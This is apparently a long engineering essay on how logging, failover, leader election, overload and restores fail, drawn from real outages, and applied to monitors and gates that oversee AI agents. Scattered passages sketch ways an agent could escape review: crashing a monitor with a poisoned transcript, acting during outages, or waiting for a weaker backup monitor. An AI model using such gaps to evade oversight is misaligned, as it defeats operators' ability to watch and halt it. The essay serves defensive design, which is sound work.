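Recovery time depends heavily on spare capacity. At 11,000 events a second, the same backlog takes 20 hours to clear, and at 20,000 it takes two. A company that buys just enough capacity for normal traffic saves money, but it may need most of a week to recover from an outage that lasts an afternoon.

The monitor is behind throughout this period. If it reads the entries in order, the ones it reads just after the repair are two hours old. Five hours later, it is reading entries that are an hour old, and it catches up after ten hours. A two-hour outage therefore delays alerts for twelve hours. If the monitor reads new entries first, new alerts are prompt, but some entries from the outage go unexamined for up to ten hours. A second two-hour outage halfway through the catch-up would raise the backlog to 108 million entries.

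Searches of a log are unreliable until any backlog has cleared, which can take hours. After repairing a fault in a security monitoring product, Broadcom expected the product's backlog to take about 8 to 12 hours to clear (*Endpoint Detection and Response Process Lineage and Incident Data Issue*). During an incident in October 2025, Datadog warned that queries covering the affected period might look incomplete (*Multiple products impacted with data delays*, 2025). An investigator who searches too early and finds nothing may wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

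### Cloudflare's failsafe

These calculations assume that the buffer itself keeps working. On 14 November 2024 one did not. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a great many websites, also sends its customers logs of activity on their sites, about 4.5 trillion entries on a typical day. A program called the forwarder selects which customers' entries to send on, using a configuration that another system regenerates every few minutes. The entries then wait in a buffer service, which keeps a separate buffer for each customer's log delivery. Cloudflare (2024) published a frank account of what went wrong:

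1. Engineers made a change to support a new type of log. A bug then produced a blank configuration, which in effect told the forwarder that no customer wanted any logs.
2. The team noticed quickly and reversed the change in under five minutes.
3. During those minutes, an old failsafe in the forwarder took effect. When the configuration was unavailable, it failed open and forwarded the logs of every customer, including those who had never asked for them.
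4. The buffer service created a buffer for each of these customers. It normally handled about 1 million buffers and now had 40 million.
5. Cloudflare had foreseen such a surge and built protections against it into the buffer service, but nobody had configured them. The service became so overloaded that engineers could not work with it normally and had to reset and restart it completely.
6. Over roughly 3.5 hours, Cloudflare lost about 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers.

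If traffic was even through the day, that amounts to about 360 billion entries. The failsafe was meant to prevent log loss, but it made the loss more than twenty times larger. Without it, the blank configuration would have stopped the logs for less than five minutes and lost at most 16 billion entries.

The failsafe was reasonable when Cloudflare introduced it, because it was meant for individual machines that briefly could not fetch their configuration, and one machine sending too much does little harm. The blank configuration was a common-cause failure that triggered the failsafe on many machines at once, and by then Cloudflare's customer list was much longer. Failing static, which means continuing to use the last good configuration, would have worked better because that configuration was only minutes old. A simple check could also have rejected any new configuration that removed every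 customer at once.

The blog Surfing Complexity cites the incident in support of a conjecture that most major incidents in reliable systems involve either someone trying to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a part meant to improve reliability. The Cloudflare case fits well, but written-up incidents are a biased sample because people rarely publish long accounts of failsafes that worked. The conjecture is a good reason to test safeguards, as Cloudflare now plans to do with regular overload tests, but not to remove them.

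AI monitoring could easily contain a similar trap. Suppose a monitor samples 0.2% of its traffic, as Anthropic's did in one category, and its designers have programmed it to review everything when in doubt, as a precaution. If it lost its sampling setting, its load would suddenly rise to 500 times the normal level, and it might soon be reviewing nothing at all.

Customers who watched Cloudflare's status page that day would have underestimated the problem. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2024), which keeps a copy of the notice, shows that Cloudflare labelled the incident "minor" and described it as "delays". Customers who believed the notice would have expected their logs to arrive eventually, so they had no reason to save other evidence while it still existed.

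### Microsoft's missing security logs

Two months earlier, Microsoft lost security logs more slowly and less visibly. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes the company's review. Microsoft had changed its log collection service to deal with a limit in it. The change could cause a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, in the part of the logging agent that uploads entries. The agents still collected events and saved them on the local machine. Restarting an agent cleared the deadlock and let it upload the saved entries. But some agents had already run out of space and overwritten their oldest entries, which Microsoft cannot recover.

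This was a gray failure, in which customers' services stayed up and most of the agent worked, so customers had little to complain about. According to Mitiga's *How missing logs impact cloud security*, the fault began late on 2 September 2024 and Microsoft detected it on 5 September. By 19 September the company had a workaround, which was to restart agents or servers, though some products had gaps until 3 October. An earlier restart would have saved many of the overwritten entries, so more entries were probably lost in the two weeks between detection and the workaround than in the three days before detection.

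The affected products included Entra, which handles logins; Sentinel, which looks for threats; and Azure Monitor, which sends alerts based on logs. Entra's records also feed into Sentinel and other security products, so one fault left gaps in the evidence in several places. Customers who had set up alerts on the missing data may not have received them. Such logs can reveal serious attacks. In 2023, the US government used Microsoft's more detailed logs to discover that Chinese hackers were stealing email from government accounts.

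Microsoft notified customers through its online message boards for administrators. cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024), a record of one such notice, dates it to 3 October, four weeks after Microsoft detected the fault. Only a customer's most senior administrator or a designated privacy reader could open the notice. Many people responsible for security would have learned of the problem from the press, where Business Insider reported it first. A Microsoft executive said the company had told all affected customers, but the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and heard nothing, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

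Cloudflare could say what share of its logs it had lost, but Microsoft's review, as quoted by Digitpatrox, mostly describes the losses in phrases such as "partially incomplete". A partial loss can be worse for an investigator than a total one, because a log missing a tenth of its entries looks much like a complete log from a week with little activity.

### What a gap can prove

Several techniques make missing or altered entries easier to notice, and the simplest is to give each entry a sequence number. If the log jumps from 1,042 to 1,045, two entries are missing. If the agents had numbered each event when they collected it, Microsoft's customers could have counted exactly how many entries they had lost. They still would not have known what the missing entries contained, or whether a full buffer or a person had removed them. A recorder that drops entries should therefore log the missing range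 and the reason, so that investigators can concentrate on unexplained gaps.

Numbers do not reveal an altered entry, but a hash chain does. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and changing a single letter of the data gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash changes the next one, and so on to the end of the log. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every later hash, and the forged chain will pass inspection. NIST suggests signing the hashes with a secret key, which prevents this as long as the forger does not have the key.

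Another defence is to send the latest hash somewhere the forger cannot reach. If the recorder does this every minute, nobody can rewrite entries older than the last hash sent without being detected. At 10,000 events a second, up to 600,000 recent entries are still exposed. The recorder can also include the latest sequence number in the message, which helps reveal whether someone has cut off the end of the log and left a shorter but valid chain.

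Sequence numbers and hashes can show that a log entry is missing, but recovering it requires another copy. NIST recommends keeping audit records on a physically different system, and warns that people with privileged access who are under audit may interfere with logging or modify records. An AI agent with administrator rights on its own log server poses the same risk. Keeping a copy on a second machine doesn't protect the records if the same administrator or agent can edit both copies.

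The table compares the techniques, assuming an unsigned chain whose hashes stay inside the log.

| What happened | Sequence numbers | Hash chain | Copy under separate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted an entry from the middle | Show a missing number | Shows a break | Still has the entry |
| Someone altered an entry | Show nothing | Shows a break | Still has the original |
| Someone rewrote the log with new numbers and hashes | Show nothing | Shows nothing | Differs from the log |
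| A full buffer dropped numbered entries | Show how many are missing | Shows a break, if the recorder had already chained them | Has the same gap, if the same buffer feeds it |
| The recorder never received the action | Show nothing | Shows nothing | Has nothing |

The last row describes the most serious limitation. An action that never reaches the recorder gets no number or hash, so the entries before and after it still link correctly. NIST's measure for write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards, likewise does not cover records before the system writes them to the audit trail. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, a hash chain of the classifiers' flags from the contractor platforms would have had no entries and shown no errors.

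Finding an action that a log missed requires comparing the log with an independent list of actions. Bills can't reveal the missing actions if the company calculates them from the same log. During Microsoft's incident, incomplete logs in Azure Trusted Signing, a service for signing software, led the company to undercharge customers, so the bills would probably have matched the logs.

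## What goes wrong when a backup takes over?

The alarm system in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, failed on 14 August 2003, the day of a huge blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada. FirstEnergy had a backup ready, but it failed too, and the operators did not realise for more than an hour that they had no alarms.

*August 14th Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, April 2004) reports that the control system's alarm program stalled while processing a single event, shortly after the last valid alarm at 14:14. New data piled up behind that event and overflowed the program's buffers. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate readings and passing them to other organisations, but it had no alarm to signal that the alarm program had failed.

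| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring power company, phones about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27. FirstEnergy has no alarm or log of this, and an operator dismisses the report. |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm program fails. All its software moves automatically to the backup server, including the alarm program, which is still stalled. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails. |
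| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines touches a tree and disconnects. No alarm sounds. |
| 15:08 | Technicians finish restarting the main server. Its diagnostics show every expected program running, but the alarm program is still frozen. |
| 15:32 | The second line disconnects. |
| 15:41 | The third line disconnects. |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working. |
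| About 16:06 | Failures begin to cascade through the grid. |

Both servers automatically paged the technicians when they failed, but the technicians did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the technicians also did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again. A single test event would have shown that alarms were not. By 15:42 the only remedy was a full restart of the control system. The operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

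The alarm failure did not cause the blackout by itself. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the grid reliability organisation NERC, rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. For example, FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space beneath its lines. But the alarm failure did deprive the operators of most of an hour's warning and made them distrust a neighbour whose information was correct. When one monitor raises an alert and another does not, the alert is usually the better evidence.

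### The backup inherits the fault

FirstEnergy's failover moved the program to a healthy machine, but the fault was in the program. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) found many similar problems when it examined 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015 to learn why services still failed despite so much duplicate equipment. A backup helps only if something detects the failure, the failover software works and the backup itself works. The paper found outages caused by a failure at each of these steps. In one case nobody was monitoring a surge in login requests. In others, backup generators did not start, or the main and secondary network devices had the same memory fault.

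The study relied on news stories and public postmortems, which gave no cause for 355 of the outages. Like other collections of published incidents, it is better evidence of how backups fail than of how often they fail.

A monitor of AI agents could easily repeat FirstEnergy's failure. Suppose one transcript contains a string of characters that crashes the monitor. The transcript remains at the front of the queue, so the backup reads it first and crashes too. After a crash or two, the queue should set the transcript aside so the monitor can continue with the rest. This should also raise an alert, because nobody has reviewed the transcript. Otherwise, an agent could avoid review by crashing the monitor.

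The backup should also start a fresh copy of the program instead of taking over the running one, but it still needs some data from its predecessor, such as its place in the queue. Claude Code's gate, for instance, halts an agent that it has refused too often, and a backup without the count of refusals would start counting again from zero.

Running slightly different software on the backup gives further protection. Upgrades caused 54 outages in Gunawi and colleagues' study, more than any other known cause, so a company could keep its backup one version behind until the new version has run for a week or two. However, the older version may lack a recent security fix.

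### The backup holds old policy

A backup gate needs its own copy of the permissions, and changes take time to reach it. Suppose they take 60 seconds, and the main gate fails just after an administrator withdraws an agent's permission to deploy code. The backup may accept that agent's deployment commands for up to a minute, which is enough time for 30 commands if the agent issues one every two seconds.

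A one-minute delay assumes that the change was already on its way to the backup. If the change exists only on the failed machine, the backup won't receive it until someone repairs that machine or repeats the withdrawal. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes changes stranded like this. Maintenance work cut off GitHub's main East Coast data centre for 43 seconds, and an automatic failover made databases on the West Coast the new primaries. The East Coast databases still held a few seconds of changes that the West Coast had never received, including 954 in one busy cluster. The West Coast then accepted new changes for nearly 40 minutes, so neither side had a complete set and engineers could not safely switch back. The service took more than 24 hours to return to normal. If one of the stranded changes had been the withdrawal of an access key, the new primary would still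 have listed the key as valid.

People may be more likely to withdraw an agent's access just before a failover than at other times. They often withdraw access because the agent is causing trouble, and an agent that overloads a system may also trigger the failover. If failovers happened at random, then with 100 withdrawals a day and a 60-second delay, there would be about a 7% chance that at least one withdrawal fell in the minute before a failover.

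Some backups use old policy on purpose. Microsoft's Entra service, which handles logins for many organisations, has had a separate backup since 2021. The backup stores session data for up to three days, according to Virtualization Review (2026). During an outage it extends existing sessions but does not start new ones. It cannot check a user's current role or group, so by default it relies on data from earlier in the session. In Microsoft's example, a rule requires administrators to pass an extra login check. The backup does not apply this rule to a user who became an administrator after the session began.

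An organisation can set the backup to deny access in these cases, but this blocks more people than necessary. The backup can't check who is in a group, so a rule meant for one group blocks everyone from the applications it covers. Customers can't test either setting in advance. Microsoft tests the backup monthly, but not on every customer's account each month.

Explicitly revoking a session still works during an outage, because the backup receives the same revocation notices as the main service. An administrator who wants to cut someone off should therefore end the person's session as well as change their role. The backup does not, however, make fresh checks for revoked certificates.

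The backup also leaves out some monitoring tools. Microsoft lists Azure's virtual machines as protected, but not the security product Defender for Cloud, or Application Insights and Log Analytics, which collect operational data. In a long login outage, machines running AI agents might therefore keep working while some of the tools that monitor them could not log in.

The system could reduce the risk by handling withdrawals of permission more strictly than new permissions, because a late withdrawal lets the gate allow something it should refuse, while a late permission only makes somebody wait. For example, it could wait for the backup to confirm a withdrawal before telling an administrator that the withdrawal is complete. The policy should also have a version number and a date, so that the backup can refuse risky actions when its copy is too old.

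### Two controllers act at once

When a backup controller stops receiving messages from the main one, it cannot detect whether the main controller has crashed or only lost its connection. If the backup takes over while the main controller is still running, both are in control at the same time.

GitHub's system for background jobs once had two controllers running at the same time (GitHub, 2020). Engineers were replacing machines in ZooKeeper, a service that helps programs agree on a leader, and added the new ones too quickly. The new machines elected a second ZooKeeper leader. A server in the job system connected to it and became a second controller, and the two controllers gave out conflicting information. About 10% of requests to the job service failed, though retries and spare queues prevented any loss of jobs. If the same fault occurred in oversight infrastructure, one controller could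 halt an agent and the other could restart it.

The usual protection is a lease, which lets one controller lead for a limited time before it must renew. According to the documentation for Kubernetes' *leaderelection* library (2024), a leader that cannot renew its lease gives up after 10 seconds by default, while the other candidates wait 15 seconds before taking over. The difference allows for clocks that run at different speeds. A crash can therefore leave the system without a leader for about 15 seconds. A shorter lease would reduce this time, but brief network delays would then cause more unnecessary takeovers.

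The same documentation warns that the library does not guarantee a single leader. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, explains why leases are not enough. Programs sometimes freeze, for instance while they free up memory, and a frozen program cannot notice that its lease has expired. Applied to a stop mechanism, his example runs as follows:

1. Controller A holds the lease and is about to send the command "resume agent 7" when it freezes for 20 seconds.
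2. The lease expires and controller B takes over. An operator discovers that agent 7 is deleting files, and B halts it.
3. A unfreezes and sends its old command. Agent 7 resumes deleting files.

A cannot prevent this by checking its lease just before it sends the command, because it may freeze between the two. The network can also delay a command after A sends it. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

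Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a controller acquires the lease. If A has 33, B gets 34, and each includes its number in every command. The machine running agent 7 stores the highest number it has received. After it accepts B's halt command with 34, it rejects A's resume command with 33. Kleppmann was criticising a particular locking method, whose designer published a rebuttal, but freezes and delays can affect any lease.

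Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a failure of this kind in October 2025. Several copies of a program updated the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Each copy checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the last one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one copy was unusually slow, and by the time it finished, it had overwritten a newer plan applied by another copy. A clean-up process then deleted the slow copy's outdated plan, which removed every address for the database in one region. The disruption spread to other services and lasted more than 14 hours. Comparing plan numbers at each write, as with fencing tokens, would probably have prevented it.

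Fencing doesn't stop every old command. A machine that has not yet received the number 34 from B will still obey an old command from A, so B should send its number to every machine as soon as it takes over. Outside services, such as an email provider, will not check a company's tokens, so commands to them need to go through a gateway that checks them.

Adding the check is not especially hard. Burrows's *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (2006), about a system at Google, reports that a similar technique was easier than making existing servers take part in a full agreement protocol. The project behind etcd, a database for coordinating programs, provides two small programs that reproduce the expired-lease problem and demonstrate the fix.

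### The backup is too small or too weak

A backup can start promptly, with the right policy and no competing system, and still be unable to do the job. On the morning of 20 October 2026, a power failure shut down europe-west2-b, one of three zones in a UK region of Google's cloud. Google designs its regional services to survive the loss of a zone, but Google Cloud (2026) reported that redirected work overwhelmed the other two zones, which delayed database failovers and raised error rates across the region. The main disruption lasted just over six hours.

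Some failovers had problems of their own. AlloyDB, a database service, took up to 95 minutes to start switching over because the notifications arrived late. Apigee X, which manages traffic between programs, is meant to keep three copies of its data in three separate zones and needs at least two of them to work. A misconfiguration had put two copies in the zone that lost power, so the service returned errors for more than seven hours. Google's security monitoring product, SecOps, was also affected. By contrast, Bigtable database customers who had paid for copies in several zones switched over as planned because those zones had enough capacity.

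If three zones share the work equally and one fails, each of the others has to do 1.5 times as much as before, which is possible only if they were using at most two-thirds of their capacity. If each zone's monitoring was running at 80% of capacity, the remaining two would each need 120%, so one action in six would not be checked. Whether the gate let those actions through or blocked them, a status page might correctly report that it was running. When capacity is short, it makes sense to slow down the agents before slowing down the monitors.

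Backups may also be less accurate, since a company may not want to pay for a second copy of its best monitor. If a model that catches 60% of dangerous actions stands in for one that catches 83%, the average catch rate over the year may barely change, but an adversary who waits for the backup faces the weaker monitor every time. The backup also needs its own alert threshold, because a score of 0.8 from one model may not indicate the same risk as 0.8 from another. If the system records which monitor scored each action, the main monitor can recheck the backup's results later.

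Failover can also make a gate too strict. During Amazon's outage, its customer support site successfully switched to another region, but a system that supplies account data then returned invalid data. The site blocked legitimate customers from opening or viewing support cases for almost three hours. Engineers had programmed the site to bypass that system if requests failed, but these requests succeeded and returned invalid data, much as in a gray failure.

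Microsoft's login backup always handles a small share of ordinary logins, which gives regular evidence that it works. A company could similarly send 1% of its agents' actions to both the main and backup monitors and compare their verdicts. This would show how much weaker the backup is, but not whether it could handle all the traffic, so the company would also need to run it at full load occasionally.

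### One fault disables both monitors

Google's power failure began with a cable fault outside the building. Either the active controller or its standby should have started the generators, but both ran identical logic and used the same sensors. Staff had disconnected a second power feed for repairs, but the sensors were on the utility's side of the open switch and still detected voltage. Both controllers therefore registered a healthy supply and never started the generators. The batteries, designed to last about five minutes, ran out. Staff tried to switch the building to another supply remotely, but the same misleading reading blocked the command. The standby could have taken over if the active controller had broken, but it had the same design error.

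A small amount of sharing can remove most of the benefit of a second monitor. If two monitors are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's downtime comes from faults that disable both. The shared faults account for 0.1% of the time, and each monitor is separately down for another 0.9%:

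0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

Both monitors are now down together about 0.11% of the time, or nine and a half hours a year, which is almost eleven times as long. Adding a third monitor with the same shared faults would only reduce this to just under nine hours. Halving the shared faults would reduce it to about five hours, so separating two monitors properly is usually better than adding a third.

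Even unrelated faults sometimes coincide. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the regional organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid was effectively without its own analysis tools from 12:15 to 16:04. This was partly because an analyst had switched off the tools' automatic trigger to fix a problem and forgotten to switch it back on before going to lunch.

Monitors of AI systems commonly share several things:

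- A cloud region. Monitors in different zones can still compete for the same spare capacity, as services did after Google's power failure.
- An identity service. During Amazon's outage, a fault in Northern Virginia prevented some customers elsewhere from logging in to the management console. Monitors on different continents may similarly depend on one login system.
- Configuration. If both monitors read the same settings, a blank file like the one that triggered Cloudflare's log loss can disable both within minutes.
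- An underlying model. Two monitors that use the same model will probably go down together when that model is unavailable. They may also overlook the same actions when it is working. If each misses 17% of dangerous actions independently, both miss about 3%, but if they have identical blind spots, both miss 17%.

Gunawi and colleagues found that power failures and natural disasters tended to cause the longest outages because they often affected the backups too. A company can look for less obvious shared faults by switching off one component at a time, such as the login system, and checking which monitors stop.

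A fault that disables both monitors does less harm if it also stops the agents. If the agents use the same model service as their monitors, they can't choose new actions while that service is down, although commands they have already started may continue. The most dangerous dependencies are those that the monitors share with each other but not with the agents, because if one fails, the agents can keep working unmonitored.

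## What goes wrong while service is being restored?

On 12 June 2025, Google's engineers found the cause of a worldwide cloud outage within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within forty. Many customers waited hours longer, partly because the restart overloaded a database.

The fault was in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. It is a gate, though mostly for ordinary software. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of the affected customers, includes Google's full report. On 29 May, engineers had added code for a new kind of quota check. They released it region by region, which normally exposes a bad change before it spreads, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did yet. The code couldn't handle missing data. It had an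 off switch but no feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers try it on internal projects first.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google copies quota policies around the world within seconds, so Service Control read the blank fields in every region, crashed, restarted, read them again and crashed again.

The off switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In larger ones such as us-central1, in Iowa, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database table they all needed to read. Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, which would have made each copy wait a random time before trying again, and longer after each failure. Engineers had to limit how many copies started at once and send some traffic to other databases.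 Recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. According to a preliminary report from Google (2025), most other regions needed up to two hours, and some products then had backlogs to clear. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* gives the official end of the incident as 18:18, seven and a half hours after it began.

Customers had little information during the first hour. The outage had taken down Google's status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

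Google restored service by bypassing the faulty check. Bypassing a quota check mainly risks letting some customers use too much for a few hours, and Google has since promised to make such checks fail open. If the check had been an approval for AI agents' actions, every action would have gone unmonitored until the check was restored.

Google also plans to roll out policy data gradually from now on, as it already did with code. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, wonders whether this will cause a future incident by leaving regions with inconsistent data. In a gate for AI agents, new permissions can spread gradually, but withdrawals should reach every region at once, since they are as urgent there as they are for a backup. Their format should be so restricted that a malformed withdrawal can do little more than block a single agent. Withdrawals should also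 be exempt from any freeze on policy changes, such as the one Google imposed on manual updates after the outage.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

Google's database was still overloaded after engineers had disabled the code that started the outage. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for overload that persists after its trigger is gone. The Google outage looks like one, though it's unclear from the report whether the database would eventually have recovered by itself.

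A system is vulnerable to metastable failure when it can handle its normal load but a brief overload would create enough extra work to keep it overloaded. Companies accept this vulnerability because it saves money. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

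Retries can have the same effect on a gate. Suppose the gate can check 12,000 requests a second and normally receives 10,000. Agents wait ten seconds for an answer and retry a failed request up to twice. The gate then freezes for 30 seconds.

1. As requests time out and return, the arrival rate rises to 20,000 a second after ten seconds and 30,000 after twenty. By the end of the freeze, 600,000 requests are waiting.
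2. The gate resumes at full speed and takes the oldest requests first. It needs 50 seconds to get through the queue, and by the time it reaches each request, the agent has stopped waiting for the answer.
3. Agents count the late answers as failures and try again. Requests keep arriving at 30,000 a second, and the queue grows by 18,000 every second.

A half-minute fault leaves the gate down indefinitely, even though it is working at full speed. It would still pass a health check that only measured activity.

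Wasted work contributes to the problem as much as the retries do. If the gate could discard expired requests with almost no processing, it would give 12,000 useful answers a second, more than the 10,000 new requests, and would gradually recover. Otherwise, operators have to reduce the load, as Charapko (2024) recommends in a talk on these failures. With three attempts per request, the queue shrinks only if fewer than 4,000 new requests arrive each second, so operators would have to pause more than 60% of the agents' work. Adding capacity could also work, but the gate would need two and a half times its current capacity.

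Backoff, or waiting longer between attempts, would not help this gate recover, because new requests keep arriving. If each one is still sent three times, longer waits delay the load without reducing it. Backoff suits a case like Google's, where a fixed number of programs each need to start once and can take turns.

AI agents may make this worse by adding their own retries. If the software around an agent sends each request three times, and the agent reissues its command twice after getting errors, one intended action produces nine requests.

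Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, most of which they found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud business over a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. The failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. Engineers directly reduced the load in over 55% of cases, but this figure may be too high because Huang and colleagues used such measures as one of the signs of a metastable failure. They also relied on their own judgement where reports lacked detail.

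Operators may be able to find out in advance whether a gate is vulnerable. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to predict when a service could fail this way, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simpler model with a similar purpose.

AI safety systems already have overload problems. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models and reduced its capacity. According to Google Cloud, customers received overload errors for almost two hours. Engineers reversed the change and added capacity to stabilise the filter. Google's report doesn't mention retries, so this may have been an ordinary overload.

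### What a snapshot brings back

When a fault or an attacker has damaged a system's data, engineers often restore a snapshot, a copy saved at an earlier time. Restoring it also reverses every legitimate change made since then, including changes to permissions. An old list of permissions is easy to overlook because it still works without errors.

If administrators withdraw 100 permissions a day and engineers restore the policy database at 15:00 from a midnight snapshot, the restore undoes about 62 withdrawals. The affected agents and people regain their access, including any whom administrators cut off that morning for causing trouble. Rules that administrators have tightened since midnight also revert to their looser versions.

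Systems can also restart with outdated software. After the power failure at Google's London data centre in October 2026, engineers had to restore some machines by hand. Google Cloud reports that several could not reach an outside software repository in time and started with an older version of their program, which slowed the restoration. A monitor that restarted without its latest patch might cause no delay, but it would miss whatever the patch had enabled it to detect.

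Restoring one component but not its neighbours creates another kind of gap. Suppose a monitor has judged log entries up to number 5,000,000, and engineers then restore the log to an earlier point, ending at entry 4,000,000. New entries start at 4,000,001, and the monitor skips the next million because its records mark those numbers as already judged.

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs in Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, found many faults with old or missing data. They examined 103 bugs in the recovery code of four widely used systems: ZooKeeper, Hadoop MapReduce, Cassandra and HBase. They sorted the bugs by cause:

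| Cause | Bugs | What it could mean for oversight infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| The system restored data incorrectly or left remnants of the crash | 29 | A halted agent's unfinished command remains in the queue and runs later |
| Recovery clashed with other work going on at the same time | 22 | An agent acts while the gate is still loading its rules |
| Other machines missed a crash or restart, or noticed it late | 18 | A gate loses its count of refusals and nobody notices |
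| The system misjudged its state after the crash | 17 | A controller resumes command on the basis of old messages |
| The system had not saved its data, or had mismanaged the saved copy | 17 | A withdrawal of access existed only in memory |

In 12 of the bugs, recovery software accepted a wrong state as correct. For example, a ZooKeeper machine crashed just after the others had voted it leader. When it restarted, it received old votes and made itself leader.

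Restarting very quickly can cause problems. A Hadoop component that managed jobs lost all its records in a crash but restarted before anything detected the crash, so another component kept sending it work that it could no longer process. Similarly, a gate that restarts within two seconds might never miss a heartbeat. It would help if each heartbeat included a number that changes with every restart.

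Recovery can also fail halfway. In 15 of the bugs, another crash occurred while the system was dealing with the first. In HBase, for instance, one server locked a crashed server's data to take it over, then crashed before releasing the lock, so the data stayed locked forever. Similarly, a recovery tool that suspended a monitor and then crashed could leave the monitor suspended.

Overall, 38% of the bugs made individual machines or a whole cluster unavailable, and 12% of the fixes were incomplete. For example, developers fixed one ZooKeeper bug by saving updates that the system had been losing, but they overlooked another type of transaction, so a related bug remained. Engineers who fix a recovery fault should therefore repeat the recovery that exposed it.

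The study can't show how often recovery fails, because Gao and colleagues included only bugs that developers had described clearly and fixed. The reports also date from 2011 to 2014, but newer systems face the same basic difficulty that a crash can happen at any moment and leave work half done.

Engineers can prevent most lost withdrawals by recording policy changes in a separate log and, before anyone uses the restored database, reapplying those made since the snapshot. If they can't reapply everything in time, they should reapply the withdrawals first. If they also store the latest policy version number outside the snapshot, a gate can refuse to start with an older policy. If engineers are restoring the database because someone tampered with it, they also have to check each change before reapplying it. They may need an older snapshot from before the tampering, which leaves more changes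 to check.

### Agents that return before their monitors

An outage doesn't always stop the agents. Google reported that in its June 2025 outage, computing resources customers were already using kept running, while access to identity, logging and monitoring services was intermittent. An agent on a rented machine could have kept working while its log entries failed to get through, as long as its model ran somewhere else.

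Even if the agents did stop, they may restart before their monitor does, because an agent's program is often small while the monitor may have to load a large model. If 200 agents each take an action every two seconds and restart ten minutes before their monitor, they take 60,000 actions without it. The monitor can review those actions afterwards only if the recorder was working.

A system may start working again before administrators regain full control of it. After the London power failure, some of Google's Memorystore databases were fully available to customers, but certain management operations remained blocked until engineers repaired the databases by hand, which took up to 24 hours. Google Cloud plans to detect such mismatches automatically. An AI agent in that condition could work, but administrators might be unable to change its permissions or halt it.

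To avoid this, agents should not start automatically when their machines do. Each could wait for a short-lived permit, issued only after the monitors have detected a test event. If the monitors fail again, the permits soon expire and the agents stop.

An operator may have tried to halt an agent during the outage, when the command could not reach it. The system should save such commands and apply them before it restarts anything. Otherwise, the agent resumes its task while the operator believes it was halted.

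Even a well-behaved agent may resume with an outdated plan. If the agent that was about to delete old branches pauses for three hours after listing them, a colleague may start using one of them again. The agent's approval also dates from before the outage. Having approvals expire after a few minutes is safer, because the agent then has to check the branches again and submit a new request.

### Reviewing the backlog

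When a monitor comes back after an outage, millions of actions may be unreviewed, and everybody wants to declare the incident over. The easiest option is to skip the backlog and review only new actions, but an adversary who knew about the outage would have acted during it. If someone also marks the skipped actions as reviewed just to clear a warning, reconciliation will no longer reveal the gap.

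Reviewing a sample is useful mainly for finding behaviour that happened many times. If an agent took 100 harmful actions, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of revealing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the monitor detects every harmful action in the sample.

Staff may instead try to review the whole backlog quickly by using a faster model or raising the alert threshold. The backlog then appears fully reviewed, but the monitor that reviewed it was weaker than the one normally used. Human reviewers also have less spare capacity than the machines, so a team that receives two days' alerts in one morning will probably read them less carefully.

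Keeping agents paused makes a thorough review much faster. In the earlier example of a two-hour outage that left 72 million entries to review, the monitor needed ten hours to catch up because new actions took up most of its capacity. It would need 100 minutes with no new actions, or just over two hours with agents at a quarter of their normal volume. Staff could also let each agent return as soon as the monitor has judged that agent's entries, which would give the agents' users a reason to want the review finished instead of abandoned.

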